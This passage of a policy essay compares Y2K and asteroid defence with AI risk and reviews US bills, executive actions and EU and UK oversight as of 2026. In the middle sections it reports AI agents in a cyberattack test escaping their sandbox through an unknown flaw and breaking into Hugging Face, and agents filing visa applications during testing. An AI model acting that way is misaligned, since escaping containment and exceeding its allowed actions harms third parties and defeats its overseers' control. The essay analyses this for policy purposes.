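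The estimate rose at first because of how astronomers calculate it. If an asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, the chance of it hitting Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, is 1.3 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. If the next observations leave Earth off the line, the chance drops to zero. Satellite operators face a similar problem when they interpret collision warnings.

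Astronomers then gave the asteroid about a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon. In early 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again, and NASA calculated that the asteroid would miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres. The agencies published each estimate as it changed, and no government had to decide on a deflection mission.

NASA owns only part of the asteroid hazard. It must search for asteroids and warn of them, and it can build a spacecraft like DART. But the Federal Emergency Management Agency would lead preparations on the ground, the Energy Department has the expertise in nuclear explosives that a very large or late-discovered asteroid might require, and only the president and Congress could approve and fund a mission. In an April 2024 exercise, officials responded to a hypothetical asteroid with a 72 percent chance of hitting Earth in 14 years. They found that the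 government was not ready to launch missions quickly and had no defined plan for managing an asteroid disaster.

### Why both hazards found owners early

Y2K had a fixed deadline of 1 January 2000, when managers would find out whether they had done enough. Asteroids have no common deadline, but scientists can estimate how often they hit and track a known one for decades, so officials could compare the danger with the cost of a search. A budget office has much less information to use when a hazard is forecast without a known date or frequency.

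Experts also agreed on what to do. Programmers knew how to correct a date, and astronomers knew how to search the sky. They disagreed about how much code to check and how small an asteroid to look for, but an agency could start work before settling those questions. Few people thought finding the faults would make the problem worse.

The asteroid search cost little by government standards. Y2K was expensive, but Koskinen did not have to raise most of the money, because organisations paid for their own computer repairs and gained most of the benefit. The Commerce Department's study *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* explains that the government deliberately left owners responsible for repairs so that they would not neglect the work in the hope of public help. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic, by contrast, gets almost none of the benefit of doing so.

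No industry profited from leaving either hazard alone. Part of the computer industry gained from action on Y2K, because some companies sold unnecessary upgrades. Trial lawyers disliked limits on lawsuits but did not stop the 1998 law. The sharpest dispute about asteroids concerned deflection. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a country able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Their objection did not apply to searching for asteroids, so NASA could start with that.

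A deadline seems to have mattered most after the government had assigned the work. Federal Y2K spending grew to almost three times the first estimate as agencies discovered how much they had to do, and Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funds. Congress also set a deadline for NASA's asteroid survey, but NASA missed it without visible consequences.

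## What the precedents imply for AI risks

Programmers knew the date of Y2K, and astronomers can estimate how often asteroids strike, but nobody has comparable information about AI accidents. The argument for naming an owner in advance therefore relies heavily on comparison with other hazards. It assumes that some AI hazards fall between agencies' mandates, that governments neglected earlier hazards of this kind until they did harm, that naming an owner then reduced the harm, and that AI resembles those hazards in the ways that matter.

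Scholars have argued for and against an AI regulator by comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that criminal and injury law were inadequate for complex algorithms, and proposed a specialist federal agency to review dangerous ones before sale. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They pointed out that an AI model is harder to define than a drug, its possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many different firms may build, adapt and use it. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules might overcome some of these problems.

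### AI hazards between mandates

Many AI hazards already fall within an agency's mandate. The FDA regulates AI in medical devices, for example, and the federal road safety agency can force a recall of cars with faulty driving software. But a cyberattack in July 2026 came from an activity that no federal agency had a duty to supervise.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment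 without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then attacked Hugging Face, apparently without instructions from anyone.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the breach. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. Three of the four types of incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the breach may meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets all.

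Several of the historical gaps have a plausible counterpart in AI.

| Kind of gap | Earlier case | AI hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Each body has part of the information | September 11 hijackers | Agents escape one company's test and attack another company |
| The activity falls outside a legal category | Shadow banking | A developer uses a powerful model internally without releasing it |
| Many bodies have duties and none can decide | Pandemics | A model helps someone make a dangerous germ |
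| Harm builds up slowly across sectors | Antimicrobial resistance | Organisations gradually hand over decisions they can no longer check |

The first two are the best supported, because the Hugging Face breach involved both. In the third, health officials, the police, companies that sell made-to-order DNA and the AI developer could each stop part of the danger. The fourth is more speculative, and it would be hard to assign because nearly every regulator would be responsible for part of it.

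### Hazards that leave no inquiry report

The evidence for the second premise comes from a biased sample. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so an unowned hazard that never does harm is not investigated. In 2000, for example, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that self-copying machines too small to see might destroy the natural world. No government put an agency in charge of preventing this, and the machines never appeared.

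Suppose inquiries examine 20 disasters and find that 10 of the hazards had no owner. This seems to show that ownership matters, but it depends on how many hazards had no owner to begin with. If there were 1,000 hazards and 100 had no owner, 10 percent of the unowned ones caused a disaster, compared with about 1 percent of the others. If 500 had no owner, the rate was 2 percent in both groups, and ownership made no difference. (The figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.)

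Inquiries also look for divided responsibility in hindsight. Divided mandates are so common in American regulation that an investigator could find one behind almost any disaster. A fairer study would list the hazards that experts feared in a given year, record which ones had owners, and follow all of them for several decades.

The second premise also oversimplifies the history. People had often noticed the hazard and even proposed a remedy before the harm came. Congress's auditors warned about derivatives in 1994, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined pension funds' borrowing four years before the gilt crisis, but officials did not act effectively on either warning.

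The bias matters less when a hazard could do enormous damage and is cheap to monitor, as with the large asteroids NASA searches for. The same reasoning supports paying officials to monitor AI incidents, but it does not justify an expensive restriction without better evidence of the danger.

### Did owners reduce the harm?

Drug regulation is one of the best examples of an agency preventing harm from a hazard it owned. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence of its safety. The drug never went on general sale there. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries.

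Kelsey's agency had the power to keep a product off the market. Other successful owners had a narrow task that they could largely do themselves, such as NASA's search for large asteroids. The record is much weaker where governments assigned a duty without enough power to carry it out. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) cannot make its members act on a risk, and Commerce cannot make a satellite operator act on a collision warning.

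For rare disasters, such as attacks on the scale of 9/11, the absence of another one after a reform is weak evidence that the reform worked. The precedents therefore support a narrower version of the third premise, that the owner of a hazard reduces harm if it can stop the dangerous activity or do the necessary work itself.

### The breach as a focusing event

The Hugging Face breach fits part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, it showed that greater harm was possible, and the public learned of it before officials had time to prepare an account. But it hurt nobody physically and did limited financial damage, so it had no victim comparable to Molly Russell.

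OpenAI's disclosure still affected Congress. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used recent attacks by AI agents to press for a vote on a bill from 2025. As Kingdon's theory would predict, the incidents gave an existing proposal a new chance.

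Other events make the breach's effect hard to isolate. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also credits public warnings in September from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees. In a November exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The question combined AI with data centres, which many voters oppose for other reasons, such as their electricity use.

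### Who is responsible in the United States

President Trump first responded to the most advanced models before the breach. He had pulled an earlier version of his executive order amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

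The order he signed on 2 June 2026 is much weaker than that. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to design a voluntary testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

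A model qualifies under this scheme because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the scheme could miss one that is unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking.

The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it. The testing scheme could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. But the government has not relied only on voluntary cooperation. According to the same report, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

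In September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord could improve safety inside each company, but no public body has to act if a company breaks its promise.

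### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

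The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the Force will consider how agencies could respond better to AI incidents under their existing powers.

Clayton has suggested going further. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said on 17 October that the Force was considering compulsory incident reports and that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat". He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, and that a company was responsible if its product hacked a website.

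The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche set up in a memorandum on 13 October. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review. On request, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open such a case and before they bring charges or settle, except in an emergency, ExecutiveGov reports. The task force can help punish the misuse of AI, but prosecutors usually act after the harm has occurred.

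The Super Intelligence Force has a duty to study AI risks, at least until it reports. It cannot itself inspect a developer or stop a test, though some of its members' agencies have relevant powers. The FTC, for instance, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. All four leaders have other full-time jobs, and Clayton's intelligence office lost much of its staff before he arrived. The president can hold the leaders accountable, but Congress did not create the Force and has set no standard for judging it.

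John Koskinen's Y2K council had few formal powers, but it had one task with a fixed deadline, and organisations had good reasons to repair their own computers. An AI developer, by contrast, may gain from skipping a safety measure if other people would bear most of the harm.

### A duty to lead and a duty to protect

In his announcement, quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, Trump told the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. This resembles the conflicted mandate of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

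The resemblance is incomplete while the Force only coordinates and advises. A president has to weigh safety against other goals, and an adviser can reasonably help with both. The conflict would become serious if the same officials began deciding whether a particular model was safe to release. They would then have a lawful reason to approve a model of doubtful safety to keep the American lead.

The administration replies that falling behind is itself dangerous. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*. He wants companies and the government to talk candidly, so that officials know about each advance without holding developers back. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

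This reply works better against some safety measures than others. A pause of several months might let a foreign competitor catch up, but an incident report takes some staff time and should barely affect the lead, so it fits more easily with both duties. Even if the administration is right about foreign competition, it could let a separate agency judge safety and have the president decide openly when the lead matters more than safety.

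### Owners in the pending bills

The Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, but Trump can still veto their bills. The main proposals already before Congress differ on who should be responsible.

| Proposal | Owner | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Department of Commerce | Suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency |
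| American AI Security Act | Commerce, with the NSA | Review powerful models before release |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy | Evaluate and monitor advanced AI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Enforce a ban and set safety rules |

The penalties in Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act include up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would apply to a similar case.

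The FRONTIER Act closes that gap by covering models that developers use internally, but its emergency power applies only to an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Officials would find it hard to show that a model was about to cause that much harm. Courts similarly required FSOC to estimate MetLife's chance of distress.

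The bill's choice of Commerce also raises the problem of conflicting duties, because the department promotes American business and also licenses exports of AI chips. In November, lawmakers criticised the commerce secretary for not acting earlier against a chip customer under investigation for suspected smuggling (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The department said it had followed proper procedure.

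The American AI Security Act would divide the job between Commerce, which would write the rules, and the NSA, which would examine each model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA has more technical expertise in cyberattacks than Commerce and no duty to promote AI companies, though its interest in using powerful models could affect its judgement. MeriTalk reports that a review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. A company could release its model if the government missed the deadline, so how much protection the law gave would depend on the NSA's staffing.

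Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also needs staff. Senate appropriators have proposed giving it about $2.68 billion for 2027, including more than $60 million to fill critical posts. The money would help CISA protect hospitals and water systems, but the agency would need different specialists to judge whether a developer could safely restart a model.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development until the new department is fully staffed and has written the required rules, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. This would avoid leaving the department powerless during its first years, but Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the staff, even if the evidence of danger had weakened. The bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department's head would adjust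 every year.

Senator Mark Warner proposes another arrangement, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would lead the testing of models. NIST has long experience of measurement but normally writes standards for others to adopt, so another body might still have to stop a company that ignored a bad test result.

### The fight over a congressional committee

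Congress has to decide who will oversee any new owner, and its members have their own authority to defend. Lieu privately proposed a bipartisan House select committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January 2027, said in October that he had not ruled one out. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

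The House has already divided work on AI among several committees. It sent the AI Kill Switch Act to its Homeland Security Committee, the American AI Security Act to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and the superintelligence ban to the Oversight Committee. Zoe Lofgren, who is set to lead the Science Committee, also lists AI among her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

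A select committee could compare these bills and question the same agency repeatedly. But the existing committees have experienced staff and, in some cases, long knowledge of the agencies involved. If a select committee could only hold hearings, it might become another body without power. The 9/11 Commission faced this problem when it asked for intelligence committees with control over both policy and funding, and Congress refused.

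Some House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to examine AI incidents quickly and advise Congress. A caucus is an informal group, so it cannot compel a company to hand over documents.

### The European and British alternatives

Responsibility for overseeing the most powerful models is clearer in the European Union (EU), where the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees their developers under the AI Act. Developers of models that could pose systemic risks must assess those risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. Arnold and Llerena note that the law also allows the EU to share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. But the AI Office also supports the development and use of AI in Europe, so it too has conflicting roles.

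Britain leaves most AI regulation to existing bodies in each sector. Its AI Security Institute tests powerful models but has no statutory power to stop a release. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The reach of such a regulator would still depend on how Parliament defined its field, as Ofcom's difficulty with chatbots shows.

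### Where AI differs from the precedents

AI changes faster than most of the hazards in these cases. Britain's first main online safety duties took effect five years after ministers named Ofcom as their preferred regulator. The Hugging Face breach came less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. A legislature that follows the usual timetable may give an agency powers over a kind of system that developers have already replaced. The legislature could let the agency update technical definitions itself, but that would give officials more discretion and legislators less control.

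Developers also hold most of the expertise. Offshore drilling companies knew more than their inspectors too, but the inspectors could visit a rig. An AI developer may use a model for months before outsiders know it exists. Arnold and Llerena therefore want governments to collect information about unreleased models and have investigators who can ask for details after an incident. An agency with a legal duty but no access to these models would mostly learn what the companies chose to disclose.

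People disagree even about whether the gravest AI hazard is real. In September, Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", while some people who had built the systems said they might kill everyone. In the Y2K debate, both sides at least agreed on what a date error was. The disagreement over AI makes it hard to write a mandate covering all its risks, but it need not prevent one for specific events. For example, officials can agree that AI agents should not break into other companies' computers, even if they disagree about what future systems might do.

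Finally, some AI harms may leave no chance to correct the mistake. Drug regulators, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors all learned from disasters that left their governments able to respond. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. If he is right about AI, waiting for a disaster to prompt action would be reckless. But his argument also makes the precedents a weaker guide, because most of these agencies became competent after a failure. The closest exception is asteroid defence, where NASA could practise on a harmless asteroid.

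### The case against an early owner

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to AI. When a technology is new, governments can still change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and change is expensive. This is a reason to act early on AI, but officials who do so may choose the wrong rules or the wrong agency.

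Assigning a hazard to an agency early can make a mistaken definition of it permanent. If a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers may find ways to produce dangerous abilities with less. Assigning an agency only part of a hazard can also give false reassurance. Once the NSA is checking whether models can aid cyberattacks, officials elsewhere may assume that someone is checking for all the other dangers.

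Critics also worry that regulation would favour large developers, which can afford auditors and lawyers. A new agency would probably have to recruit from these companies or rely on their advice. Rules written this way could keep out smaller competitors without making the largest models safer. If regulation delays a useful system, it also harms the people who would have benefited, although they may never know it.

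These objections apply most strongly to giving one agency broad licensing powers from the start. They apply less to an agency that begins by collecting incident reports and inspecting tests of unreleased models, with a limited power to halt tests that endanger others. Such an agency could learn which hazards need stricter rules, but it would still need protection from officials whose main duty is to keep the country ahead in AI.

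The history of genetic engineering shows that early rules can be loosened later. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the possible dangers of moving genes between species. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set safety rules for the laboratories it funded, before anyone was known to have been injured by the work. The agency relaxed many of these rules over the following years as experiments suggested that the danger was lower than some scientists had feared.

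NIH was an imperfect owner because it funded the research it regulated, and its rules did not apply to private companies working without its money. The absence of a disaster also does not show that the rules prevented one. But the scientists who best understood the research had asked for caution, and they could test whether their fears were justified in secure laboratories before the techniques spread widely. An AI agency would have a similar opportunity only if developers gave it early access to their models and kept dangerous tests contained.
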